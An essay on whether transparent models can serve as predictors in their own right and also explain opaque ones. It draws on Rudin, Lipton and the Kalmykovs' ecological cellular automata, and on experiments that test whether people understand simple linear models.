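# Can transparent models stand on their own and also explain opaque ones?

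## What does the hypothesis claim, and what evidence would it need?

A predictive model is a procedure that turns inputs into an output. For example, it might use a patient's age and blood pressure to estimate their risk of death, or the load on a beam to estimate how far it bends. A transparent model is one whose parts and workings a person can follow. Much of the literature calls these models "white-box" or "inherently interpretable". With an opaque or "black-box" model, people see the outputs but cannot follow how the model reaches them. A grey-box model combines a known mechanism with parts that its builders fit to data.

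According to a hypothesis with roots in theoretical ecology, transparent models can serve as understandable systems in their own right and can also explain opaque systems, including those of other fields. In *Manifesto for transparent mathematical modeling*, Kalmykov, Kalmykov and colleagues complain that black-box models dominate science and hide the mechanisms under study, and they offer white-box models of ecological systems as a remedy. These two claims often come with a third, that people who understand a model will trust it and that their trust will be justified. Evidence for any one of these claims is not evidence for the others, so each needs its own test.

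### Transparent, grey-box and opaque models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) presents a transparent model short enough to apply without a computer. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or have more than three prior offences at any age. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm found these rules in records from Broward County, Florida.

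A deep neural network that labels photographs is opaque because it is complex. It passes pixel values through many layers of arithmetic, and an engineer who can print out every number in it still cannot follow why it labeled a photograph "husky". Rudin distinguishes this opacity from that of a trade secret. Her main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate a person's risk of reoffending. Publishing the neural network would not make it understandable, but COMPAS's documentation suggests that people could follow the score well enough if its owner published it.

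Hooke's law, which gives the pull of a spring as a constant times its extension, is a transparent model on its own. If an engineer adds a correction for wear, but has no equation for it and has to fit a curve to measurements, the combined model is a grey-box model.

The hypothesis spans fields that use "white box" and "black box" differently. Engineers have traditionally called a model a white box if its knowledge comes from physical law and a black box if it comes from data, so even linear regression is a black box. Machine-learning researchers instead ask whether people can follow the model. *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models* (Boos, Mälzer and colleagues, 2025) places the two criteria on separate axes, with Hooke's law and the deep neural network in opposite corners. It calls a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of questions, "data-grey"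 because it learns from data but is still readable. The finite element method, which divides a structure into many small pieces and solves physical equations for them, is "human-grey" because it rests on physics but is hard to follow. If the test is whether a person can follow the model, a small decision tree is transparent and a vast physical simulation may not be. *XXAI* (Kalmykov and Kalmykov, 2024) also requires the model's rules to come from the general theory of the field.

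### What it means to follow a model

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, finds three different things that people mean by transparency.

A model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person can take in the whole model at once. Given the inputs and parameters, they could work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton calls this simulatability. Because people can hold only so much in mind, it depends more on a model's size than on its family. A list of three rules is simulatable but a list of a thousand is not, and a compact neural network may be easier to simulate than a deep decision tree. The path that one case takes through a tree may be short even when the tree is enormous, so someone could check any single decision without understanding the model as a whole.

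A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. For example, a branch of a decision tree might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs are not decomposable, however simple their arithmetic. Intuitive meanings can also be fragile. In a linear model, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

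Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will converge to a single solution, even on unseen data. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep learning.

In practice, a model can have some of the three properties and lack others. Linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks, and then they keep their algorithmic transparency but lose decomposability. Calling a model transparent therefore means little unless the sense is specified. For the hypothesis, simulatability seems the most useful of the three, since it can be tested by showing people the model and a new input, then asking them to predict the output. Algorithmic transparency seems less useful because a judge or a doctor learns very little about a particular model from a proof about its training procedure.

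### Building a predictor and explaining one

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) states the two jobs as formal problems. In the transparent box design problem, a researcher has a dataset *D* of past cases with their correct answers, and wants a learning procedure that turns *D* into a predictor *c* that people can understand. In the explanation problem, an opaque predictor *b* already exists, and the researcher wants an account of it. The account may be a surrogate, which is a transparent model that imitates *b* on all inputs. It may also give only the reasons for one output, or show *b*'s behaviour visually, for example in a plot of how the predictions shift as one input varies.

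A designer compares the outputs of *c* with the correct answers, while someone who wants to explain *b* compares them with the outputs of *b*, right or wrong. Researchers call the closeness of the match between *c* and *b* fidelity.

A transparent model can be as accurate as an opaque one and still explain it badly. Suppose two models each predict correctly for 70 people out of 100. If their errors fall on different people, they disagree about 60 of the 100, and neither is useful as an account of the other. Rudin's three-rule list is probably a real case of this. On the Broward County data, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, so it solves the design problem about as well. But it would likely mislead as an account of COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors and, on Rudin's reading, does not seem to depend heavily on criminal history. The rule list uses little besides age and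 prior offences.

A surrogate can also fail by accurately copying a model's mistakes. Rudin recounts that during the 2018 California wildfires, BreezoMeter's proprietary model rated the air as good while people were reporting ash on their cars. A perfect surrogate of that model would also have rated the air as good.

A close match in outputs also doesn't show that a surrogate is faithful, meaning that it gives the real reasons for the opaque model's outputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race still carried weight after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data and that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear surrogate could pick up race where COMPAS does not use it. Her objection applies only to the claim about how COMPAS works.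 ProPublica also reported, as Guidotti and colleagues recount, that Black people who did not reoffend received high-risk scores twice as often as white people who did not, a finding about outputs that doesn't depend on a surrogate.

### Four claims and their tests

With these distinctions in place, the hypothesis and the idea about trust come to four claims:

1. A transparent model does its task well enough, and people understand it.
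2. A transparent model can give a faithful account of an opaque one.
3. Transparent models can do the same for opaque systems in other fields.
4. Understanding a model raises people's trust in it, and the model deserves that trust.

| Claim | What to measure | Baseline | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Good enough, and understood | Error on unseen cases; how well people predict the model's outputs and spot its mistakes | The best opaque model on the same data, with equal effort in tuning; people who have not seen the model's workings | An accuracy gap that matters for the task; people who see the workings predict outputs no better than people who do not |
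| 2. Faithful account of an opaque model | Fidelity on unseen cases; whether changing the features or parts that the account names changes the opaque model's output as the account implies | A trivial surrogate that always gives the commonest output; a rival surrogate with different reasons | Low fidelity, or high fidelity with reasons that the opaque model does not use |
| 3. Carries over to other fields | Predictions under new conditions and interventions; independent evidence for the mechanism | The best existing theory or opaque model in that field | The model fits old data and fails under new conditions, or a different mechanism fits equally well |
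| 4. Trust rises and is deserved | Trust, and separately whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice | The same advice without the workings; people alone; the model alone | Trust does not rise, or it rises as much for wrong advice as for right |

The row on other fields requires interventions because explaining a natural system takes more than explaining a model. A surrogate only has to match what the opaque model computes. A physician or an ecologist wants to know how the world works, and even a fully readable model can mislead them about that. Lipton describes a model for predicting death from pneumonia that gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept their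 death rate low.

Zapata Gonzalez (2026) argues in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* that any model trained to predict, transparent or not, exploits correlations, and reading it reveals those correlations. Predicting what would happen if someone changed something also requires a causal framework. Suppose that advertising brings people into a shop and that their visits drive sales. Someone who understands a sales formula perfectly could still raise the advertising figure, leave the visits figure unchanged, and get a wrong forecast, because the visits would have changed too.

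The claim about trust is partly about people and partly about the model. Kalmykov (2024) states it most strongly in the highlights of *XXAI*, where transparent AI "ensures the trustworthiness of automated decisions". Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) are more cautious in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, a review of 183 publications that treats transparency and explainability as one of six requirements. The others are human oversight, fairness, robustness and accuracy, privacy and security, and accountability. A transparent model may still fail to meet any of these five.

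Lipton asks what it means to trust a model. If trust is confidence that the model performs well, a good record of accuracy should be enough, and transparency adds nothing. Trust might instead be a feeling of ease with a familiar mechanism, which may serve no purpose. Or it might be willingness to hand over control, in which case it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Relying on a model that errs only where people would also have erred does no added harm, but a model that errs on cases people find easy needs a supervisor.

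In an anecdote from the magazine Nautilus, a mathematically sophisticated insurance company that valued every percentage point of accuracy still chose a rule-based model over a more accurate neural network, because its people could relate to the rules. This is some evidence that people prefer models they understand, but a buyer's preference is not evidence that trust in the model is deserved. Deserved trust would require appropriate reliance, which means following the model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

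### Three levels of evaluation

Several of these tests depend on finding out whether people understand a model. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) criticises the field for relying on a sense that "you'll know it when you see it" and proposes three levels of evaluation instead.

At the most demanding level, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded, the people who would use the system do the real task with it. If the purpose is diagnosis, doctors make diagnoses, and the experimenter checks whether the explanation helps them catch errors or discover something new. As a tough baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how much explanations written by other humans help with the same task. Such experiments take a good deal of time and money. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for explaining language-processing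 networks, notes that researchers in that area rarely run them.

Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people but simplifies the task, so that members of the public can replace specialists. In one design, people choose the better of two explanations. In another, called forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a third, they say what would have to change in the input for the model to give a different answer. The second and third designs seem to be better tests of understanding, because the first measures which explanation people like.

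Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A researcher picks a measurable stand-in for ease of understanding, such as the depth of a tree, the number of rules or the number of non-zero weights, and then shows that a method scores well on it. Most of the work on complexity that Guidotti and colleagues reviewed takes this approach, and they found no real experiments on how long people take to understand an explanation.

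A proxy of this sort cannot establish understanding by itself. Anyone who shows that a method produces sparser models and concludes that people will find them easier is assuming that somebody has already tested whether sparsity helps people. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore consider proxies most appropriate after human experiments have validated them. Understanding also depends on the reader. A rule count is the same for a clinician and a hospital ethicist, yet a domain expert may prefer a larger model that confirms known facts to a smaller one. Different proxies can also give conflicting results. For a list of rules that a user reads from the top, one can measure the total number of conditions or the average number a user must check before a rule applies. A long list whose first few rules settle most cases scores badly on the total but well on the average.

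Proxies are still useful, because accuracy and fidelity compare sets of outputs and can be measured without human subjects. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose that the evaluation should match the claim. A computational experiment can show that an algorithm finds shorter rule lists at the same accuracy, but showing that people understand those lists better requires a study with people.

### Transparent models or explained opaque ones?

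These tests bear on a policy dispute. In a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, such as those in criminal justice or medicine, people should build transparent models instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

She first argues that simple and complex methods are often about equally accurate on structured data (tables whose columns have natural meanings) once the data has been carefully prepared. She adds that the usual comparison on a fixed dataset understates the value of transparent models. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Much larger gains came from reading the models, noticing errors in the data and false assumptions, and starting again. The most accurate predictors at the end were sparse models.

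Rudin also argues that an explanation that matched the opaque model perfectly would make the model superfluous, since one could use the explanation instead. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If explanations agree with the model 90 per cent of the time, one in ten is wrong, and the user cannot tell which. Some explanations also leave out too much to be useful. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, can look essentially the same whether it is explaining the label "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute".

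Opaque models are also hard to combine with human judgement. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and a judge who does not know this cannot correct for it. Long questionnaires introduce further errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, more than half of all 130-entry surveys will contain a mistake, or about 73 per cent if the mistakes are independent.

Some of Rudin's arguments are stronger than others. An approximate explanation can be useful if its users know where it fails, so imperfection alone is a weak objection. Her argument that users usually lack that knowledge is stronger. She also says she has never met a high-stakes problem that required a fully opaque model, but her experience, though wide, leans towards structured data. She defines interpretability broadly, as constraints that make a model useful to someone or keep it consistent with domain knowledge.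 Under this definition, it is hard to find a task for which no interpretable model exists, and a model can easily count as interpretable before anyone has checked whether people understand it.

One argument for explaining an accurate opaque model, rather than replacing it with a transparent one, is that the replacement may be less accurate. Lipton, who is no enthusiast for post-hoc explanation, warns that developing transparent models to win doctors' trust might clash with the longer-term aim of improving health care. A demand for transparency may even be a concession to institutional bias against new methods. Explaining a model after training does not reduce its predictive performance. Lipton also points out that this is the only kind of interpretability humans offer, since people give reasons for their decisions without revealing how their brains reached them. The accuracy argument is stronger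 for images and natural language than for tabular data, a distinction also made by Zapata Gonzalez, who sides with Rudin on tabular data. Transparent models can also be hard to build. Rudin concedes that finding the best small model is often a hard computational problem and requires domain knowledge, and that many organisations have no analysts trained to do it.

People can defend explanation while believing that present methods work poorly. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) concludes that most available methods give accounts that are, at best, locally reliable but globally misleading. It proposes improving explanation through interactive methods that let people question and contest decisions. Lipton warns that developers who train a system to produce explanations people find satisfying may get plausible but false ones, a danger that interactive methods would have to avoid.

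Rudin proposes that, for high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy an opaque model when a transparent one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the transparent alternatives are. Both rules accommodate Lipton's worry, because both allow an opaque model that is more accurate. When the opaque model is more accurate, a hospital or court still has to decide how much accuracy it would give up for a model its own staff can check, and that depends on whether they can actually check it.

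## What did the ecological models behind the hypothesis show?

Vyacheslav and Lev Kalmykov, who work at biophysics institutes of the Russian Academy of Sciences in Pushchino, developed the hypothesis over more than a decade from small computer models of competing plants. They recommend their method to science in general in the Manifesto, and to developers of artificial intelligence in a paper on "eXplicitly eXplainable AI" (XXAI). Both texts cite the same ecological results as evidence.

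Transparent models have different roles in the two texts. For a natural system such as a meadow, Kalmykov and colleagues want a transparent model to replace the opaque one and reveal the mechanism. For neural networks, Kalmykov and Kalmykov (2024), in *Towards eXplicitly eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, would leave the network opaque. They liken searching for a logical explanation of its decisions to looking for thoughts in a brain with a scalpel. They propose adding a transparent "partner" that reasons from known rules and checks the network's decisions during and after training. Such a partner might catch a wrong decision without explaining how the network reached it.

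### Two conditions for transparency

The Manifesto sets two conditions for a fully transparent model. Operational transparency means that the modeller builds the system from basic elements and can see every element's state and every interaction between neighbours at each step. Semantic transparency means that the rules use explicit concepts and follow from the axioms of a general theory of the domain.

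Conway's Game of Life meets only the operational condition. In this computer game, cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. A viewer can see every event, but the cells do not represent anything in particular. The Kalmykovs replaced the rules of an existing Game of Life program with ecological ones. The result is still a cellular automaton, a grid of sites that all change state at the same time, each by the same rules. The Kalmykovs' central hypothesis is that deterministic cellular automata meet both conditions when their rules come from the theory of the domain.

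By this standard, the best-known equations in ecology are black boxes. The Lotka-Volterra model describes two competing species with a pair of equations, of which the first is

*dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ (1 − (N₁ + αN₂) / K₁)*

Here *N₁* and *N₂* are the sizes of the two populations, *r₁* is the first species' growth rate, and *K₁* is how many of its members the habitat can support. The coefficient *α* is the effect of one competitor on the first species, relative to the effect of one more member of its own species. Most machine-learning researchers would call this model transparent because it is short and each parameter has a meaning. The Kalmykovs call it a black box because it contains no individuals. The coefficient measures how strongly the competitor affects the first species but doesn't show how one plant loses its place to another.

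This is a reasonable complaint about the equations as an account of nature, but it has little to do with whether a person can follow them. The Manifesto applies the same label to most of modern physics. Chance also counts against a model. In *A white-box model of S-shaped and double S-shaped single-species population growth*, Kalmykov and Kalmykov (2015) class an earlier cellular automaton of five grass species, by Silvertown and colleagues, as a grey box because its rules are probabilistic. That model used invasion rates measured in experiments, yet this scale ranks it below a white-box model that uses no measurements.

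### How the automaton works

Each site in the grid, or lattice, is a patch of ground with enough resources for one plant. It is free, occupied or in restoration, the period after a plant's death when the patch recovers. A site's neighbourhood is the set of nearby sites from which a plant can spread into it. At each step, an occupied site goes into restoration. A free site, or one that has just finished restoration, becomes occupied if its neighbourhood contains a living plant. Otherwise, it is free. All sites change at once, so each new state depends only on the previous step.

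The models use a two-dimensional hexagonal lattice, but a line of seven sites is enough to show how the rules work. Here, a site's neighbours are the sites immediately to its left and right. The symbol 0 marks a free site, 1 an occupied site, and R a site in restoration.

| Step | Line | Living plants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0001000 | 1 |
| 1 | 001R100 | 2 |
| 2 | 01R1R10 | 3 |
| 3 | 1R1R1R1 | 4 |
| 4 | R1R1R1R | 3 |

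At step 1, the first plant has died and its offspring occupy the two sites beside it. At step 2, those plants have died too, and their offspring have spread outwards and back into the middle, which has recovered. From step 3 onwards, the line is full and alternates between four plants and three.

The same thing happens in two dimensions, where a plant can spread to all six adjacent sites. The population grows from 1 to 6, 13, 24, 37 and then 54 plants. At the second step, 12 of the 13 plants are on an outer ring and one is back at the centre. Without competition for space or a need for recovery, the numbers would be 1, 6, 36, 216, 1,296 and 7,776. On a lattice of 50 by 50 sites whose opposite edges join, the population follows an S-shaped curve and levels off at step 32.

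When each plant has at most three offspring, the curve has two S-shapes, and the model shows why. The advancing front leaves gaps behind it. Growth stalls at around step 49, when no wholly empty areas remain, and picks up again as plants from colliding fronts fill the gaps, until the population levels off for good at step 98. The standard equation for S-shaped growth doesn't represent gaps or fronts, so it couldn't explain this. This is probably the best illustration of what the Kalmykovs want from a transparent model.

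They take the cycle of states from a 1946 theory by Norbert Wiener and Arturo Rosenblueth about how excitation spreads through heart muscle, in which each point passes through rest, excitation and a period when it cannot respond. They suggest that their results could in principle carry over to other subjects because the theory is general. But the theory leaves a lot open, including whether a patch recovers in exactly one plant lifetime and where offspring should land. The XXAI paper says that axioms should come from "sincere, deep and honest immersion" in the subject. This is sensible advice, but it gives an outsider no way to tell good axioms from bad ones.

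### Can complete competitors coexist?

The Kalmykovs' main ecological claim concerns the competitive exclusion principle, which the biologist Garrett Hardin stated in 1960 as "complete competitors cannot coexist". According to this principle, if two species depend on the same limiting resource in the same uniform habitat, the fitter one will eliminate the other. Yet rainforests, reefs and plankton communities contain many similar species living side by side. Ecologists call this the biodiversity paradox.

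In the two-species model, the species are identical except that the stronger one wins every contest for a site. The weaker species gets a site that is ready for occupation only if no plant of the stronger species borders it.

In *A solution to the biodiversity paradox by logical deterministic cellular automata*, Kalmykov and Kalmykov (2014) look for coexistence in ecosystems of two to four sites. A line of four sites, again a simplification, shows how it can arise. A is the stronger species and B the weaker. The line starts as 0AB0, becomes ARRB, and then alternates between RABR and ARRB forever. B survives because no site it could take is ever next to a living A when the site becomes available.

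If B starts one site further from A, the result is different. A0B0 becomes RARB and then ARAR, and B is extinct. The weaker species can even win if it leaves the stronger one nowhere to put its offspring, as in AB0, where A dies out. The 2014 paper includes such a case and says the outcome depends on the starting positions and the shape of the habitat.

The four-site example contradicts Hardin's sentence if the sentence is read as a claim about every conceivable habitat. It is weaker evidence against more careful versions, such as the ecologist Simon Levin's, which the Kalmykovs also quote. Levin denies only that such species can reach a stable equilibrium, and the balance in the example is not stable in any ordinary sense, because it ends if one plant starts one site further along.

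The Kalmykovs had already reported coexistence on larger lattices. In *A mechanistic verification of the competitive exclusion principle*, Kalmykov and Kalmykov (2012) placed one plant of each species at random on a lattice of 26 by 26 sites with joined edges, and repeated the experiment 20,000 times for each number of species. Two species coexisted in 75.0 per cent of runs, three in 38.4 per cent and four in 9.2 per cent. Coexistence required an even number of sites along each side of the lattice. With an odd number, the stronger species always eliminated the weaker. The Kalmykovs attribute coexistence to population waves that pass through each other, as plants of one species spread through gaps left by the other.

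The model's rules suggest a simpler explanation. In this version, offspring skip the adjacent sites, and each of their two coordinates either matches the parent's or differs from it by two. On an even-sided lattice, a plant on a site with two even coordinates can therefore have descendants only on sites with two even coordinates. This splits the habitat into four groups of sites, and plants in different groups can never compete for the same site. On an odd-sided lattice, crossing a joined edge switches a coordinate between odd and even, so the four groups merge into one.

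It seems that species in this model coexist when they start in different groups, and the stronger species wins when they start in the same one. The reported percentages fit this explanation closely. The chance that two randomly placed plants start in different groups is 3/4, or 75 per cent. For three plants it is 3/4 × 2/4, or 37.5 per cent, and for four it is 3/4 × 2/4 × 1/4, or 9.4 per cent.

This undercuts the claim that the model violates the exclusion principle. The 2012 paper quotes ecologist Michael Palmer's version of the principle, which applies only if "species have the opportunity to compete", and species in separate groups have no such opportunity. The Kalmykovs could reply that the plants share one uniform habitat and that avoiding conflict is the mechanism they describe. But they call that mechanism a special case of resource partitioning in space and time, and ecologists already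 accept that species can coexist by dividing up a resource.

Because the Kalmykovs published every rule, a reader can work out this explanation on paper, which would be impossible if the rules were secret. But the published rules did not make the model's overall behaviour obvious, and the Kalmykovs obtained their percentages from simulations. The model is decomposable in Lipton's terms, since each state and rule has a plain meaning, though nobody could work through all 676 sites by hand in a reasonable time.

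### The new principle and the living world

The Kalmykovs conclude that the exclusion principle needs rewording. In their version, the weaker species dies out if each of its individuals meets and loses to a member of the fittest species every time it tries to use any limiting resource. They argue that these conditions are so strict that they rarely occur in nature, and so the biodiversity paradox disappears.

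The reworded principle is hard to dispute, because a species that fails in every attempt to use what it needs will die out. The companion principle is similarly hard to dispute. It holds that competitors will coexist indefinitely if all of them keep access to every essential resource and the ability to use it, other things being equal and barring a global catastrophe. An ecologist can't use either principle to predict which species will survive in a particular meadow without a way to find out whether the principle's conditions hold there.

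The Kalmykovs' papers contain no field data on how rarely nature satisfies the conditions for exclusion, which is an empirical question. The Kalmykovs follow Hardin in holding that only theory can establish the exclusion principle. That may be right for the principle, but a solution to the biodiversity paradox has to explain why real species coexist. According to the 2012 paper, ecologists had already proposed at least 120 explanations, and showing that another mechanism is possible doesn't establish that it operates anywhere. The model also differs from the classic case of the paradox, plankton, which drift in water while the model's plants stay in place.

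The growth models have the same limitation. The 2015 paper names real lawn grasses as prototypes, including red fescue and Kentucky bluegrass, but it compares the model's growth curves only with those of another model. The Kalmykovs say there that their main goal was to demonstrate the method, not to imitate these grasses.

An example in the 2012 paper shows why an outside check matters. When waves of the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* collide, they appear to pass through each other. Experimenters marked individual cells with a fluorescent protein and found that the waves bounce back. Both mechanisms produce nearly the same pattern from a distance, so researchers needed observations and computer models of individual cells to tell them apart. The Kalmykovs' model of interpenetrating plant populations would need similar evidence, for instance from mapping the shoots of two grasses in a plot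 as they spread into each other.

The Manifesto tends to blur this distinction between a model and the system it represents. It says that "a transparent model of the system is its mechanism". The automaton shows its own mechanism, but a meadow may work differently. The same caution applies to a 2021 study that the Manifesto lists among its successes. According to the Manifesto, this study tested and rejected the limiting similarity hypothesis, which holds that competing species must differ by some minimum amount to coexist. A model alone can show that its own axioms do not require such a limit, but living species might still be subject to one.

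There is little evidence of how other ecologists received this work. Lev Kalmykov's list of publications includes papers in *Acta Biotheoretica*, *PeerJ* and *Ecological Modelling*, so the models were published in scientific journals. The XXAI paper cites only the Kalmykovs' own papers for its list of ecological problems that the models have solved. A question on the PeerJ website, asking whether the plankton paradox might come from incorrect wordings of the exclusion principle, had 27 views. This suggests limited attention, but it doesn't show whether the argument is right.

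### From plants to neural networks

The XXAI paper, published in *Information Fusion* in 2025, claims that XXAI "is able to automatically verify the reliability, security and ethics" of neural networks' decisions. The Kalmykovs argue that a transparent program should take over the supervision of these systems because human supervision is expensive and too slow.

The ecological models did not test this claim. They are the paper's working examples, and the paper contains no experiment in which a cellular automaton checks a neural network. A test would require a set of a network's decisions in some domain, an automaton with rules from that domain's theory, and a count of the wrong decisions the automaton caught and the right ones it rejected.

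The Kalmykovs nevertheless write that their "comprehensive analysis" of the hypothesis "fully confirmed it". The hypothesis is that cellular automata with rules from domain theory can overcome four old barriers to rule-based AI: opaque mathematics, ambiguous terms, the lack of a common theory of the world, and the explosion in the number of options a program must search. The analysis is a conceptual argument supported by citations of the earlier models. At most, those models show that the method is feasible for a simplified ecosystem.

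Parts of the paper also fit poorly with the claim that the hypothesis was confirmed. The Kalmykovs write in the highlights that the four barriers "have been overcome", but in their closing programme they say researchers still have to find a universal ontology, meaning a shared set of explicit concepts, and an ethical foundation common to humans and AI. They offer their general theory of living systems as a basis for the ontology. A program could hardly check whether a decision was ethical before someone had supplied the ethical rules.

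The Kalmykovs' answer to the search problem is also doubtful. They propose to avoid search by letting local rules determine each next state, so that computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the system and the length of the rules. This works for simulating plants, which do not choose between strategies. Chess, which they cite as an ancient cellular automaton, is harder because its rules only determine which moves are legal. Both players can see the whole board and know every rule, but they still have to search for a good move.

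For many tasks that people give to neural networks, such as recognizing a husky in a photograph, no one has even the axioms that an automaton would need to derive the right answer and compare it with the network's.

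## Do people understand the models that are called transparent?

The Kalmykovs' automaton has simple rules, but its overall behaviour is hard to predict from them. Similarly, people can be able to read each part of a model that predicts prices or illnesses without understanding how the whole model behaves. Researchers have often counted any decision tree or set of rules as interpretable because of its form. Far fewer have tested whether people could follow a particular tree or set of rules.

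A linear model can be transparent and still hard to understand. Each coefficient gives the change in the prediction when one feature changes and all the others stay the same, which may rarely happen if the features correlate. For example, an apartment with an extra bedroom usually has an extra room in total, so to find out how an extra bedroom changes the prediction, a reader has to add the coefficient for bedrooms to the one for total rooms, which may be negative. A patient reader can do this with eight features, but with hundreds of correlated features, a reader can look up any coefficient and still have little idea what the model will predict for a realistic case.

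Decision trees become hard to follow as they get deeper. A tree 20 questions deep can have more than a million endpoints. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) contrasts a tree of five nodes with one of 5,000, which nobody would find as interpretable, and notes that earlier work gives little guidance on the limits of human reasoning.

Even a tiny model is hard to follow if the reader does not know what its inputs mean. A rule that predicts smoking from "ALT" and "GTP" means nothing to someone who has never heard of these blood tests.

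### Predicting apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran the largest experiments on this question, described in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). The four experiments involved 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

In the first, 1,250 people estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Four groups had the help of a linear model and a fifth had none. One version of the model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Its formula was

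*price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000*

The other version used eight features, including the distance to the subway and the maintenance fee. For each version, one group saw the coefficients and another saw only the predictions. The two versions were almost equally accurate, and on typical apartments they gave identical predictions after rounding to the nearest $100,000, so the groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

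After ten practice apartments, participants moved on to new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The table shows the average results on ten typical apartments, in thousands of dollars.

| Group | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's prediction | Error of own estimate |
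|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | 132 | 155 | 233 |
| Two features, hidden | 206 | 144 | 232 |
| Eight features, visible | 261 | 164 | 248 |
| Eight features, hidden | 239 | 151 | 234 |
| No model | – | – | 331 |

People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at predicting its output, but they still missed by $132,000 on average. Anyone who had done the sum would have landed on the right figure or very near it, so many participants must have estimated. They did so even though the model was simulatable in Lipton's sense, meaning that a person could work through it.

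The eight-feature model did worse. People who saw all its coefficients predicted its output less accurately than people who saw none. A linear model with only eight features therefore failed the standard that the first section set for claims of understanding. Part of the reason may be that the model put a negative weight on the total number of rooms, to allow for the correlation with bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that this looked like an error to some participants.

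People understood the small model better but did not follow it more closely. On typical apartments, the group that saw the two-feature formula strayed from its predictions about as far as the group with the hidden eight-feature model strayed from that model's. This made their estimates less accurate. The model alone was off by less than $180,000 on average, and every group that had its help was off by more.

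### Catching the model's mistakes

The experimenters made up an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature formula values it at $1,516,000, which is too high, because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom however few bedrooms there are. People who saw the workings of either version stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not (p = 0.003). This was the most surprising result, because a person who understood the formula might be expected to notice the error and mark the price down.

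The results for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms were less clear. The two-feature model overpriced it by $541,000. The groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's, although the estimates of those who saw its workings were further from the true price. People with no model estimated its price most accurately.

A second experiment, with 750 new participants, cut the prices to a tenth in case New York's property market had confused people. The results were much the same.

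Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two explanations for the missed errors. The numbers on the screen may have distracted people from the odd layout. People may also have anchored on the guess of the model's output that they had just written down. Those who could simulate the model well wrote down a figure that was too high, while those who could not see inside it tended to assume, wrongly, that the model would allow for the layout, so they wrote down a lower one.

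The other two experiments bear on these explanations. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and then revised their estimates. People who saw the model's workings were no worse at correcting its mistakes than people who didn't. People also moved their estimates no further towards the predictions of a visible two-feature model than towards those of a hidden eight-feature one. In the fourth, 800 people used the two-feature model without first guessing its output, which removed that source of anchoring. Half of them saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again corrected the model's mistakes less when there was no warning, but the difference between the groups was no longer significant when there was one.

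The fourth experiment shows that anchoring is an incomplete explanation and that attention matters. It is weaker evidence for what Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call information overload, since the formula had only two coefficients and a constant. The formula may have led people to check the sum instead of looking at the apartment, without overwhelming them.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out, however, that they found their trick apartments by reading the formula. They could see from the large coefficient for bathrooms where the model would fail, which would have been harder with a hidden model. The formula therefore helped researchers who were looking for the model's weaknesses, but not lay people who were pricing one apartment after another.

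The experiments used one kind of model in one domain, and none of the participants took part as an expert. Doctors who use a model every day might learn to spot its errors. That would need its own test, because the researchers had intuitively expected a visible model to make errors easier to catch.

### Which kinds of complexity hurt

Going from two features to eight made a large difference to lay readers, but this does not show whether size alone was responsible. Researchers have looked at this more closely with decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. They asked people on Mechanical Turk, in separate tasks, to predict the model's answer, check a suggested answer, and say whether a change in the input would alter whether that answer was correct. They used two subject areas and varied the rules in three ways.

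Introducing new intermediate concepts was the biggest obstacle. Making the model larger had a smaller effect, and repeating the same terms in several rules had the smallest. This order was consistent across tasks and subject areas.

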